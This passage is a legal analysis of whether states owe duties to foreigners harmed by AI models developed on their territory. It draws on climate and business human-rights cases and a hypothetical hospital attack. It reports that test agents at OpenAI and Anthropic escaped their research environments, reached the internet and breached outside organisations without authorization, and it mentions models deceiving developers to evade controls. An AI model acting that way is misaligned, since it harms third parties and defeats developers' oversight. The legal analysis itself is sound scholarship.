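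Agents also raise a difficulty that these texts were not written to address. The *Corfu Channel* duty concerns people who use a state's territory to injure others, and nobody at OpenAI was using American territory to attack Hugging Face or Australia. The Dutch wording fits this case best. It covers harmful activity that uses networks in a state's territory, provided the state knows or should know of it, so it can apply even if nobody meant to attack.

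### The argument from precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, avoid the dispute about cyberspace by combining the precautionary principle with the right to life. They start from AI experts' warnings that there is a non-trivial chance of AI causing human extinction. The precautionary principle holds that where harm could be serious or irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay preventing it. They consider this a general principle of international law that therefore covers AI, even though states have agreed on nothing specific about AI. The right to life under human rights treaties requires a state to protect people from threats that others create, as well as not to kill them. They conclude that states already have an obligation to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

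The step that relies on the right to life is fairly well supported. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that the duty to protect life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private parties. Its comments are not binding, but courts take them seriously.

The status of precaution is much less settled. In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization declined to decide whether it was customary law. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" toward that status. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ thought a precautionary approach might help to interpret the river treaty, but refused to shift the burden of proof to Uruguay on that basis. In the climate opinion, precaution affects how diligent a state must be once it has a duty to prevent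 harm, which is a smaller role than Druzin and colleagues give it. Their argument could perhaps still hold, since the right to life supplies the duty and precaution would only determine how much doubt excuses delay.

Extending the precautionary principle from the environment to AI is harder to justify. The principle's best-known statement, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, concerns environmental degradation, and courts have applied it to polluted rivers, seabed mining and climate change, where there were measurements and an accepted way of arguing about them. Forecasts of extinction from AI rest mostly on the judgement of experts who disagree widely. A defender can reply that precaution exists for this kind of uncertainty, but the ICJ requires "plausible indications" of a risk before a state must act, and a court would have to decide whether expert worry alone is enough. Even if it was, the court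 might find that a modest testing law satisfied the duty, because the principle does not specify which measures a state must take.

The argument is also of limited use to the hospital patient. Extinction would kill the people of A too, so A's duty to its own population covers that risk, whether or not A owes anything to foreigners. The patient in B was a foreigner abroad, and the family would have to show that the treaty protects people in that position, which is the subject of *Duarte Agostinho v Portugal*. B also no longer needs precaution to complain about break-ins by agents, because precaution is for unconfirmed risks and since July 2026 this one has happened.

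### What was foreseeable, before July and now

Foreseeability means that the person or state under a duty knew, or should have known, of a danger in time to do something about it. B would have to show that A could have expected this kind of harm, but not that A could have predicted an attack on this particular hospital. Negligence law applies a similar test to companies, and California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" for OpenAI (quoted in Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's chronology lends this some support. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this behavior meant, and the tests resumed.

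But this is evidence about the company, and a private firm's knowledge does not count as its government's, for the same reason that its conduct does not. A claim against the United States would therefore depend on what American officials knew or could have found out.

Before July 2026, governments had good reason to expect people to misuse AI for hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. The harm in version one of the hospital case was foreseeable by then at the latest. But an AI agent attacking strangers on its own initiative was still mainly a forecast. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, to which about thirty countries nominated experts, treated loss of control over AI as a possibility on which experts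 disagreed.

More evidence soon followed. Anthropic disclosed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). OpenAI's agents also tried unsuccessfully to access the US Department of Education's website, so the US government can hardly claim it had no warning. According to the advisory firm Sibenco, the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents against real people and organisations, all within four days of testing in late July. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face.

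In the climate opinion the Court said that the care a state owes can rise as knowledge improves. Applied to AI agents, this would roughly mean that a careful home state should have been informing itself before July 2026, for example by requiring developers to report when they lost control of a model. If California's figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed only a third of its incidents, so a government without such a requirement could not have known how often developers were losing control. Now that the danger has materialised, the state should also make sure that developers contain and monitor the agents they test. Australia had to wait for an email from the company, but the home state should itself warn other governments when it learns that an agent has reached their systems, as Albania should have warned the British ships.

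These precautions do not seem unusual or prohibitively expensive. OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, and that its current monitoring would have detected the activity against Australia and alerted staff. That could help an injured state prove causation, which Bosnia failed to do when it sought compensation. Australia could cite OpenAI's statement to argue that a rule requiring such monitoring in June would have stopped the breach.

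Timing would still count against Australia, because a court would judge the United States by what it could have known on 18 June, before any of these incidents was public. Timing also matters a great deal in the hospital case. If the agent in version three had broken into the hospital in June 2026, A could plausibly say that it had only disputed forecasts to go on, but it could not say that about a break-in in December. B would have to choose its proposed remedy carefully, though. Monitoring might have saved the patient, but cutting test agents off from the internet would not have, since the agent in version three was working for a customer and needed access to do its job.

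### What home states require of developers in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute that sets safety requirements for the most advanced models in general. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is the situation in version three. A bill would do little for A's defence, because the ICJ looks for working laws and enforcement. If anything, drafting the right measures without passing them would show that the government understood the risk.

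California has gone further than Congress, which helps the United States because the law of state responsibility treats the acts of regional governments as acts of the state. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework has to cover models that the company uses only internally, so the law is relevant to what happened in July. But a risk is catastrophic under SB 53 only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, so one patient's death would be far below the threshold. Each company also largely decides for itself what precautions to take. If a developer lost control of a model and someone died, SB 53 would require it to tell California's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent danger to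 life, but would not require anyone to tell B.

SB 53 might not have required a report on the Hugging Face or Australian incidents, since nobody was hurt. It also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to evade controls, but only where this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, which lawyers could dispute. California has instead brought claims under general consumer and nuisance law. That is still enforcement, so the United States could cite it as a sign of diligence. However, California sued four months after the attack, and a due diligence claim mostly concerns what a state did beforehand.

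The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act mostly excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, the stage at which the incidents of 2026 began. It also defines serious risks by their effect on the EU. If A were France, where Mistral is based, a court could find much fuller rules than in the United States, though they were written mainly to protect Europeans.

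China's 2023 rules on generative AI services have the same feature in a stronger form. They require providers to take responsibility for content and, in many cases, to pass a security assessment before launch, but they apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies that develop a model without offering it to that public are exempt. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call in general terms for better monitoring of AI risks. A Chinese company that offered an agent only to foreign customers would avoid most of the specific duties, and those customers' countries would bear the risk.

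B could use this against any of the three. The duty to prevent is about harm abroad, and a law that protects only a state's own public is poor evidence that the state took care to protect anyone else's. A could answer that safety rules often protect foreigners without mentioning them, since a developer that must control its agents to protect people in Sacramento also protects people in Canberra. That answer is fair for rules that apply to a model's development, as SB 53's partly do, but it doesn't work for rules that apply only once a company offers a model to the home public.

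## Duarte Agostinho v Portugal: whether people abroad can claim human rights against the state where harm begins

So far the complaints have come from B. If B's government chose not to pursue A, the patient's family would need a claim of its own, and human rights treaties are the main part of international law that gives individuals one. But a state normally owes treaty rights only to people within its human rights jurisdiction, and the patient was never in A. The European Court of Human Rights considered much the same problem when six young people in Portugal brought claims over climate change against 32 other states.

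### The claim from Portugal

Forest fires killed more than sixty people in Portugal in the summer of 2017 and around 45 more that October. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), ash covered the garden of three of the applicants, and smoke kept one of them out of school for days. None of them was hurt, but the fires persuaded them to go to court. They applied in September 2020, when the youngest was eight, against Portugal and 32 other states, including France, Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom.

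The applicants complained that states had permitted emissions on their territory, exported fossil fuels, imported goods whose production caused high emissions, and let their companies extract or finance fossil fuels abroad. The applicants said this endangered their lives and homes. Their claim was largely that states had failed to prevent harm by others, like the claim the hospital patient's family would bring against A.

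Nobody disputed that people living in Portugal were within Portugal's jurisdiction. For the other states, the applicants accepted that none of the grounds the court had recognised covered their case, and they asked for a new one. They argued that a state should owe rights to people whose "Convention interests" it controls, meaning the life, health and homes that the European Convention on Human Rights protects. They said that the other governments could regulate the emissions that made the heat worse, that governments had foreseen this effect for decades, and that Portugal could not protect its residents alone. They asked only that each state limit its own emissions, which it could do within its own territory, and they suggested that the new rule could cover only people in the Convention's member states.

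### Control of territory and control of persons

Article 1 of the Convention obliges member states to secure rights to "everyone within their jurisdiction", which normally means everyone on their territory. The European Court of Human Rights recognises two main exceptions, and its *Extra-territorial jurisdiction of States Parties to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2018) gives examples of both.

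One exception applies when a state controls territory abroad. In *Loizidou v Turkey* (1995), a Cypriot woman could not reach her home in northern Cyprus because Turkish troops occupied the area. The court held that a state with effective control of an area abroad must secure Convention rights there, even if it exercises that control through a local administration.

The other is control of persons. In *Öcalan v Turkey* (2005), Turkish officials arrested the Kurdish militant leader Abdullah Öcalan on an aircraft at Nairobi airport. Turkey did not control Nairobi, but once Kenyan officials had handed him over, he was under Turkish control and therefore within Turkey's jurisdiction.

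This second exception also covers people whom the state never detained, if its agents commit isolated and specific acts of violence against them that involve "an element of proximity". In *Carter v Russia* (2021), the court applied it to the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London. If A's intelligence service had used a model to shut down the hospital and kill a particular patient, the family could have relied on this exception. But a court would have to decide whether an attack over a network is close enough, because the case law on proximity concerns beatings, shootings and a poisoning.

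An older decision is closer to the situation of an ordinary AI company, because it concerned a private company's product that the home government tolerated and that people in another country said had wronged them. In 2005 a privately owned Danish newspaper published twelve cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad. A Moroccan man and two Moroccan associations complained that Denmark had permitted this, and in 2006 the court dismissed the case because nothing linked them to Denmark's jurisdiction. The decision was short and concerned religious offence rather than a death.

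### Why the judges refused

The judges agreed with the young applicants that states ultimately control public and private activities on their territory, and that those activities harm people abroad who have no say in the emitting state's democracy. They also called climate change a truly existential problem. But they held that none of this could create a new ground of jurisdiction.

The European Court of Human Rights based part of its reasoning on its earlier cases about Belgian visas and French nationals held in Syrian camps. In those cases, it had held that a state does not have jurisdiction over people abroad merely because a decision taken at home affects them or because the state could have helped them. The judges added that a court must establish jurisdiction before it asks what the state should have done, and that the gravity of the harm cannot establish it.

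The Court also rejected the applicants' central idea, holding that jurisdiction requires control over "the person himself or herself", not over the person's interests. Otherwise, it reasoned, almost anyone in the world harmed by climate change could bring a claim against any member state, and governments could not foresee whom they owed rights to. That would turn the Convention into "a global climate-change treaty". The Court also thought it would be artificial to limit the rule to member states' territory, because climate change crosses those borders.

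The applicants had warned that being able to sue only Portugal would leave a gap in protection. The judges disagreed, because each state must answer for its own share of climate change whatever the others do. They applied that principle on the same day in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, upholding a complaint from an association of older Swiss women that Switzerland had not regulated emissions adequately. This approach helps people who complain about their own government, but it gives someone in Portugal no way to complain about Germany's share.

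The claim against Portugal also failed because the applicants had not brought a case in the Portuguese courts, even though Portugal's constitution contains an enforceable right to a healthy environment. The judges therefore dismissed the whole application.

### What the ruling would mean for the hospital

Some of this reasoning applies only to the climate. The judges stressed that emissions come from basic activities such as transport, housing and farming, that nobody can trace them to a few dangerous installations, and that they cause harm through a long and unpredictable chain of effects. Version one is different because the harm came from one model on the company's own servers. A rule for cases like that would not allow claims from everyone on earth, but it might allow them from a great many people, because a popular model has users in most countries and some of those users will use it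 to attack other people.

The rest of the reasoning is general. A never had control over the patient, whatever it could have done about the company, and the Danish cartoon case suggests that the rule holds even when the source of the harm is a single private firm. The family would lose under the Strasbourg test in all three versions. A resident of A who died in the same way in a hospital there would at least be within A's jurisdiction, and the family could try to build on *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

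The family in B might still acquire some rights against A through legal proceedings there. If A's authorities opened a criminal investigation into the death, A might then have to investigate it properly. If the family sued the company in A's courts, A would owe them a fair hearing. The Strasbourg court held in 2006 that Italy owed one to people who had sued there over the deaths of relatives in a NATO bombing. Neither right would have required A to make the model safer.

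### Wieder and Guarnieri: the data came to Britain

Seven months before *Duarte Agostinho*, the same court ruled for two people abroad without using either exception. Joshua Wieder lived in Florida and Claudio Guarnieri in Berlin. Both believed that British intelligence agencies might have collected their messages through bulk interception, and the British tribunal that hears such complaints had held that the United Kingdom owed them no privacy rights under the Convention while they were abroad.

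On 12 September 2023 the court disagreed. The agencies searched, examined and used intercepted messages in Britain, so any interference with privacy happened there and was within Britain's ordinary territorial jurisdiction. The judges compared it to searching a house, which a state could hardly excuse by saying the owner was abroad. They also found a violation of the right to respect for private life.

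Strasbourg Observers (2023), a blog on the court's case law, called the judgment "laconic and largely undertheorised", and its brevity makes it hard to know how far the ruling goes. On a broad reading, Britain owed the two men rights because it controlled something of theirs that the Convention protects, their messages, even though it did not control the men themselves. That reading is very close to what the young Portuguese applicants asked for, and it is hard to sustain after *Duarte Agostinho*. On a narrower reading, Britain owed the men rights because their messages, like a house, were located in Britain when the state interfered with them.

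Even the narrow reading could matter for AI. People everywhere type medical worries and business secrets into hosted models, and the company may store and process these in its home state. If that state's intelligence agencies searched the conversations, *Wieder* would apply almost directly, wherever the users lived. The outcome is less certain if the company misuses the data. The Convention also obliges states to protect privacy against private firms, but a foreign user would have to persuade the court that this protection extends to everyone whose data is in the country. That seems a small extension of *Wieder*, because the ruling depended on where the interference happened, not on who was responsible for it. But the judgment concerned a state's own agencies, and later judges could limit it to them.

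In the European Union, such a claim would mostly supplement existing law. The EU's data protection regulation already binds companies established there, wherever the people whose data they process live. Someone abroad would need to rely on *Wieder* only if the authorities failed to enforce the regulation.

Suppose the agent in version three of the hospital case copied the patient's records to a server in A before it disabled the hospital. The family might then have a privacy claim against A over the records but, oddly, no claim over the death. It would probably not help them that the computation that killed the patient also took place in A, since the applicants were not helped by the fact that fuel that warmed Portugal was burned in Germany and Poland. In *Wieder*, the thing that the state interfered with was in Britain, whereas the patient's life was in B.

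### The rival test: control over the source

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights for most of Latin America, had already taken the opposite view in a November 2017 advisory opinion (OC-23/17). Colombia had asked what duties states have to people abroad when those states build very large infrastructure projects in the Caribbean region (Siwior 2021, *The Inter-American Court of Human Rights Advisory Opinion OC-23/17*). The court held that people abroad are within a state's jurisdiction if the state has effective control over the activities that caused the damage and the resulting violation of their rights. It reasoned that the state where an activity takes place is the one that can prevent it from causing harm elsewhere. Druzin and colleagues rely on this opinion in arguing that states must already regulate AI.

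Children brought the first important test of the idea. According to the Committee on the Rights of the Child's *Decision adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2021), sixteen children from twelve countries, including Greta Thunberg, complained in September 2019 that Argentina had done too little about climate change. They filed the same complaint against Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. The lead applicant, Chiara Sacchi, was from Argentina, but most of the others had no connection with the country. Argentina replied that it had no power over children elsewhere and that nobody had shown a causal link between its conduct and heat in France or a fire in Tunisia.

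The committee, a UN body of experts, adopted the Inter-American test. It found that Argentina had effective control over the source of the emissions because it could regulate the activities that produced them and enforce its rules. The harm was foreseeable, since Argentina had signed the UN climate convention in 1992. Emissions from its territory contributed to the harm, and the contributions of many other countries did not excuse it. The harm also had to be significant, which means more than detectable but not necessarily serious. The children said they had suffered asthma, malaria and dengue fever, among other things, and the committee accepted for the purposes of jurisdiction that this was enough.

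The committee then dismissed the complaint because none of the children had tried the Argentine courts. The children argued that a procedural rule would bar claimants who lived abroad and owned no property in Argentina, but they could not point to anyone it had blocked in comparable proceedings. They also relied on a rule that the International Law Commission had proposed for claims governments bring on behalf of their citizens. Under that rule, victims of cross-border pollution need not first sue in a country they never chose to deal with. The committee repeated that mere doubts about a remedy do not excuse people from trying it.

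France, Germany and Turkey were respondents in both sets of cases, and neither group of young people won. These states have jurisdiction under the Convention on the Rights of the Child over a child in the Marshall Islands whom their emissions harm, but they have no jurisdiction under the European Convention on Human Rights over a child in Portugal.

The hospital family would do better under the source test, at least at first. In version one, A can regulate the company and its servers, the kind of control the committee accepted. By December 2026 the danger was foreseeable, and a death is significant harm. The main dispute would be over causation, because a criminal chose to attack the hospital. The claim is weaker in version two, because A has no control over a copy on a criminal's machine in another country. The family would have to argue that the source was the model's publication, which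 A could have regulated.

They would also have to try A's courts first, although the committee does not require people to bring a claim that domestic law would inevitably defeat. If A barred claims against the government for injuries suffered abroad, as the United States does, the family could argue that there was no remedy to try.

The source test may not cover AI. The Inter-American Court developed it by reading the American Convention together with environmental law, which it described as "an extensive corpus iuris", and *Sacchi* was also about the environment. A court applying the test to AI would have to decide whether the test depends on that environmental background. The same doubt arises about whether the duty to prevent extends to computer networks. However, the rights at stake are the ordinary rights to life and health, which apply whether pollution or software causes the harm.

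### The arguments for each test

In *Due Diligence and Extraterritorial Human Rights Obligations*, which predates *Sacchi*, Besson argues that the source test confuses two kinds of control. Control over the source of a danger helps to show how much care a state must take once it has a duty, but whether a person has human rights against the state in the first place depends on the state's control over that person. Treating the first kind of control as the second turns "a mere capacity to harm someone" into a right of that person not to be harmed. *Sacchi* somewhat supports this criticism, because the committee established jurisdiction using foreseeability and the ability to intervene, which are the usual conditions of due diligence.

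Besson still holds that all states share a responsibility to support human rights elsewhere, which includes regulating their multinational companies. But states do not owe this responsibility to the victims, so the patient's family could not claim it and would again depend on B's government.

Those who favour the source test think the Strasbourg position rewards states for sending danger abroad. In Verfassungsblog's *States’ Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024), the lawyer Armando Rocha points out that a state can be responsible under general international law for harming people to whom it has no obligations under the Convention. AI would make this worse. China's rules on generative AI protect only its own public, so a company there could sell people abroad an agent that it could not lawfully offer at home. Under the Strasbourg test, a state would not breach the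 human rights of people abroad by writing its rules this way.

The critics can also cite the Strasbourg court itself, which has often held that a state may not commit violations on another state's territory that it could not commit on its own. The court applies that principle to the acts of a state's agents, such as shooting across a border. It has not explained very clearly why it should treat a government that knowingly lets a company do comparable damage so differently.

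The judges' best argument against the source test is that it has no natural limit. Rocha suspects that they feared almost eight billion possible applicants, and perhaps also the consequences for military operations and cyber activity. Supporters of the test can reply that causation, foreseeability and the need to use domestic courts first would reduce the number of applicants. Those filters did little to limit jurisdiction in *Sacchi*, where the committee accepted jurisdiction over claimants from Alaska to Palau. They would exclude more claimants in an AI case, where a claimant would have to identify a particular model and an attack it made possible.

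In Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision*, Corina Heri calls the Strasbourg court's rejection of the case predictable but not inevitable. Single judges and small committees had already rejected three other climate cases, but the court would not have sent this one to its largest panel if the answer had been obvious. It could perhaps have accepted the case and found a procedure for the many that would follow, as it has done before with large groups of similar complaints.

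Rocha offers a way to reconcile the two tests, in which states may owe Convention duties to people abroad who cannot enforce them in Strasbourg but could do so in national courts. The text of the decision makes this hard to accept. Article 1 defines whom states owe rights to, not just who may apply to the court, and the judges found no support for making a state apply the Convention to people outside its jurisdiction. A national court may well go further, but it would need a basis in its own law.

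### Later rulings, and the states they bind

Two advisory opinions of July 2025 touched on the dispute without settling it. In OC-32/25, on the climate emergency, the Inter-American Court built on its 2017 opinion, recognised a right to a healthy climate and asked states to supervise companies with heightened diligence. Like the 2017 opinion, OC-32/25 is about the environment. In its own climate opinion, which is very important to B's claim, the ICJ accepted that human rights treaties can sometimes apply beyond a state's borders. It declined to say when, because that depends on the terms of each treaty.

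The Strasbourg court itself widened its interpretation of control over persons in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v Russia*. It held that Russia's planned military attacks across Ukraine brought the people affected within Russia's jurisdiction, even in places Russia did not hold. That could help victims of a cyberattack that a government carried out as part of a war, but it does not help people harmed by a private company's model.

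For most AI harm, the choice of test makes no practical difference yet, because the states that matter most are outside these systems. The European Convention would cover Mistral's home state, France, and Google DeepMind's work in London, but not the United States or China. The United States has ratified neither the American Convention nor the children's convention. China has ratified the children's convention but has not accepted the complaints procedure that the children used in *Sacchi*, and only children can claim rights under that treaty. The family could petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights against the United States under a 1948 declaration, but the US government does not regard that declaration as legally binding.

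## Yassin v Canada: a home state's human rights duties for its companies abroad

Residents of Bil'in, a Palestinian village in the West Bank, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee about Canada and two companies registered there. Their complaint was narrower than the one in *Duarte Agostinho*, which concerned the emissions of whole economies. The Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and can hear individuals' complaints against states that have joined an optional protocol to that treaty. This was the first individual complaint it had received about a state's responsibility for its companies' activities abroad. The villagers lost in 2017, but the Committee accepted that such responsibility can exist.

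### A village, a settlement and two companies

The UN Human Rights Committee's *Decision adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2017) sets out the account of villagers from Bil'in, in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Israel declared part of the village's land state property in 1991. Builders later put up a neighbourhood of the settlement of Modi'in Illit on about 70 hectares, a quarter of the village's historical land. Two Quebec companies, Green Park International and Green Mount International, were among the main builders and marketed the flats to Israelis. The villagers lost pasture and the olive groves their parents and grandparents had planted.

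Village representatives first filed four petitions with Israel's Supreme Court and won one in part. The judges agreed that the route of Israel's separation barrier served the new neighbourhood rather than security, and the authorities moved the barrier in 2011. The petitions against the construction and the 1991 declaration failed.

In July 2008 the villagers sued in Quebec, arguing that the companies had helped Israel commit the war crime of moving its own population into occupied territory. The judge declined to hear the case under *forum non conveniens*. The companies' president had sworn that they were in Quebec only for Israeli tax reasons and had no assets in Canada. The witnesses lived in Israel or the West Bank, and Israeli courts would have had to enforce any order. The judge also thought the villagers were shopping for a favourable court. They lost their appeal, and in 2011 the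 Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear the case.

In their 2013 complaint to the Committee, they said that Canada had failed to regulate the companies and had left the complainants without a remedy. They did not treat the companies' conduct as Canada's own. The hospital patient's family would make much the same complaint about A.

Canada replied that the villagers were never within its jurisdiction. It said that no Canadian official had done anything in the West Bank, and that the companies' registration in Quebec was a "tenuous and indirect" connection. Canada accepted that UN committees had urged states to control their companies abroad, but argued that this encouraged states to use a power and did not prove they had a duty to use it. The villagers answered that Canada had effective control of the companies, and that a state able to prevent or remedy a violation has a responsibility to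 do so.

### The missing link

The Committee accepted part of the villagers' argument. It found that the companies were within Canada's jurisdiction because they were registered and paid taxes there. It held that a state must, in some situations, ensure that such companies do not impair Covenant rights through their activities abroad, particularly when the alleged violations are as serious as these.

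The complaint failed at the next step because the Committee had too little information to connect Canada's obligations, the companies' actions and the harm to these villagers. It did not know what rules Canada had for such companies, or how far Canada could in practice have regulated building work in the West Bank. It knew too little about the companies' exact role and how their work had affected the villagers' rights. It also could not tell what Canada could reasonably have known at the time, including whether the consequences were foreseeable. It therefore declared the complaint inadmissible without deciding whether Canada had done anything wrong.

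The villagers could perhaps have supplied much of this. Canada's company and war crimes laws are public, and an expert could have explained what powers officials had. Both companies had joined the first two Israeli cases as respondents, so the court files may well have shown what they built and under which permits. Signed statements from each villager would have answered Canada's objection that the complaint was almost entirely legal argument. Canada's knowledge would have been the hardest part to prove. Letters to Canadian ministers or reports from Canadian diplomats written during construction would have helped, if any existed.

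A trial in Quebec might have produced some of these documents. Instead, the Committee took into account the Quebec judge's reasons for refusing a trial when it assessed the connection with Canada. That seems hard on the villagers, whose complaint was partly about that refusal. But the judge's findings were relevant. Both companies were close to being shells, and Canada had a fair point that it could learn little about a building site in the West Bank from a tax arrangement made for Israeli purposes.

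Two members of the Committee, Olivier de Frouville and Yadh Ben Achour, agreed with the result but thought their colleagues had not explained when such a complaint would succeed. They pointed out that a duty to regulate companies does not by itself bring the people those companies harm within the state's jurisdiction, a point close to Besson's objection to the source test. They suggested two conditions for jurisdiction. The state must have had a real capacity to regulate the company's activities, and it must have actually known about those activities and their necessary and foreseeable consequences for human rights.

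The hospital family would start from a stronger position than the villagers. An AI company that develops and runs its model in A has its staff, servers and money there, so A could not dismiss the company's link to it as just a tax address. But the family, like the villagers, would struggle to prove its case, since the company holds the records. The Committee decides on written submissions and cannot order a company to hand anything over, so the family would probably need a lawsuit or a police investigation in A to get the evidence first.

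The two members' test would also be harder to meet than the Committee's own wording. By late 2025, A could foresee that criminals would use hosted models for break-ins, but the patient's death was hardly a necessary consequence of weak supervision. Version three comes closer to meeting the test, though A could deny that it actually knew what the agent was doing. In version two, as under the source test, the family would have to base its complaint on the model's release.

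### General Comment 36: the right to life

In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee turned the principle in *Yassin* into general guidance in its *General comment No. 36 (2018) on article 6*, which interprets the right to life. Under paragraph 22, states must take legislative and other measures over activities on their territory that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable impact" on the right to life of people elsewhere. This expressly includes the activities of companies based there, and covers activities that take place only partly in the state. The Committee cited *Yassin* as authority, although the villagers had lost.

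Paragraph 22 fits a hosted model well, because the company trains and runs the model in A and the death in B was foreseeable, at least in general terms. A would contest the word "direct", because in version one a criminal chose the target. It could also argue that paragraph 22 sets out how states should behave without giving the patient a right to complain. Paragraph 63 covers everyone over whose "enjoyment of the right to life" the state has power or effective control. This is very close to the control over interests that the Strasbourg judges rejected as a basis for jurisdiction in *Duarte Agostinho*. But for people abroad, paragraph 63 refers to the state's own "military or other activities", and A would argue that selling a commercial AI model is not one of them.

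The Committee has since applied the broader idea of jurisdiction to a shipwreck. In October 2013, more than 200 people drowned when a migrant boat sank in waters where Malta was responsible for rescue. Italy had taken the first distress calls and had a navy ship nearby. In a decision published in 2021, the Committee held that the victims were within Italy's jurisdiction because Italy's decisions had affected them directly and foreseeably. However, the Italian officials were in contact with people they could have saved, a much closer relationship than a regulator in A has with a patient in B.

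Courts vary in how far they follow these non-binding comments. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it should give the Committee's interpretations "great weight", but in 2021 it declined to follow another UN committee's reading of the treaty on racial discrimination. A court in A could likewise decline to follow paragraph 22.

### The other texts on home states

The UN's second general covenant covers economic, social and cultural rights, including the right to health. In General Comment 24, published in 2017 shortly before the *Yassin* decision, the expert committee that monitors this covenant went further than the Human Rights Committee did. It concluded that states must take steps to prevent and redress violations abroad by businesses they can control, especially where victims have no effective remedy in their own country. The duty covers companies that are incorporated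 in the state or have their headquarters or main place of business there. A state breaches the duty if it did not take reasonable measures that could have prevented the harm, even if the harm also had other causes. The state need not have foreseen the violation, provided it was reasonably foreseeable.

This is the most helpful of the texts for the hospital family. A could not avoid responsibility merely because a criminal had also contributed to the death, and its officials' ignorance would not excuse it if they should have known. The family would still have to show that reasonable measures could have prevented the attack, and Bosnia's claim for compensation failed on that point.

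The difference between the two committees comes mainly from the treaties. The civil and political covenant obliges a state only toward people in its territory and jurisdiction, while the economic and social covenant has no such general clause and refers to international cooperation. Kanalan, in *Extraterritorial State Obligations Beyond the Concept of Jurisdiction*, finds the result hard to justify because some rights appear in both treaties. A state's duties abroad over the freedom to form trade unions, for example, would depend on which treaty a claimant cited. The patient's family could describe the death as a violation of the right to life or of the right to health.

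In 2011, a group of international lawyers and human rights experts set out similar duties in the Maastricht Principles on states' obligations abroad. The principles require a state to regulate companies that have its nationality or their centre of activity there. They also require it to act when harm originates on its territory, which would cover a model running on servers in A. The villagers described the principles to the Committee as a restatement of existing law, while Canada called them the opinion of prominent scholars. Canada was right about their formal status, because governments did not negotiate or adopt them. Their weight with a court therefore depends on their reasoning.

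Governments did endorse the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), through the Human Rights Council, and the text favours A. According to the commentary on principle 2, human rights law did not "generally" require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, though it usually allowed them to. The commentary adds that states have strong policy reasons to tell companies to respect human rights everywhere. The introduction states that the principles create no new legal obligations, and a later proposal for a binding UN treaty on the subject is still a draft.

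Canada relied on this commentary in *Yassin*. De Frouville and Ben Achour replied that the absence of a general duty does not rule out a duty in particular cases. The commentary also describes the law "at present", meaning 2011, before either general comment was issued. But the committees that wrote those comments cannot change the law by themselves, and states have not clearly accepted the change. The most defensible position is probably that the two covenants impose a duty on a home state when its company causes grave and foreseeable harm abroad and the state could have acted, but that a government which denies this still has a respectable argument.

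### The American position

The United States, which joined the civil and political covenant in 1992, rejects the argument at a much earlier step. Article 2 of the covenant protects individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". In its *Observations of the United States of America* (2015), the US government treats these as two conditions that a person must meet together. A US State Department memo (2014) quotes the department's legal adviser telling the Committee in 1995 that states had voted to add the words about territory. On this reading, the patient in B would have no rights under the covenant against the United States even if an American agent had carried out the attack.

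The UN Human Rights Committee reads the two conditions as alternatives. In its *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report of the United States* (2023), it regretted that the US government had kept to the narrow reading despite contrary rulings of the International Court of Justice and the practice of other states. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, concluded in 2010 that neither the text nor its history required that reading, but the government did not adopt his advice.

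The American limit applies to the wording of certain treaties. Just Security notes that the United States does not take the same view of customary human rights law. That difference matters if American officials kill or torture someone abroad. It would not help the hospital family much, because there is little sign of a customary human rights rule requiring a state to regulate its companies to protect people in other countries.

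### What the texts on AI add

In June 2026 the UN human rights office published a study of states' duties over AI. The CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that the study concluded states must regulate private companies throughout the AI supply chain, including developers. The office recommended impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of systems in use. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* reports that the office also asked states to cooperate on cross-border risks and avoid regulatory gaps. B could cite the study as evidence of what a careful state does. But the study is advice, and its recommendation that governments cooperate does not give the patient's family a claim.

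The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) is less useful to B because it focuses on governments and businesses that buy or use AI made by others. It would be relevant if the hospital had bought a faulty AI system. The experts noted that the duty to protect human rights applies at every stage of a system's life, so leaving developers out of the study does not exempt them. They also criticised the EU's AI Act for letting companies export systems that it bans inside the EU. China's rules on generative AI have the same weakness. General Comment 36 would count against both, at least where the exported system endangers lives.

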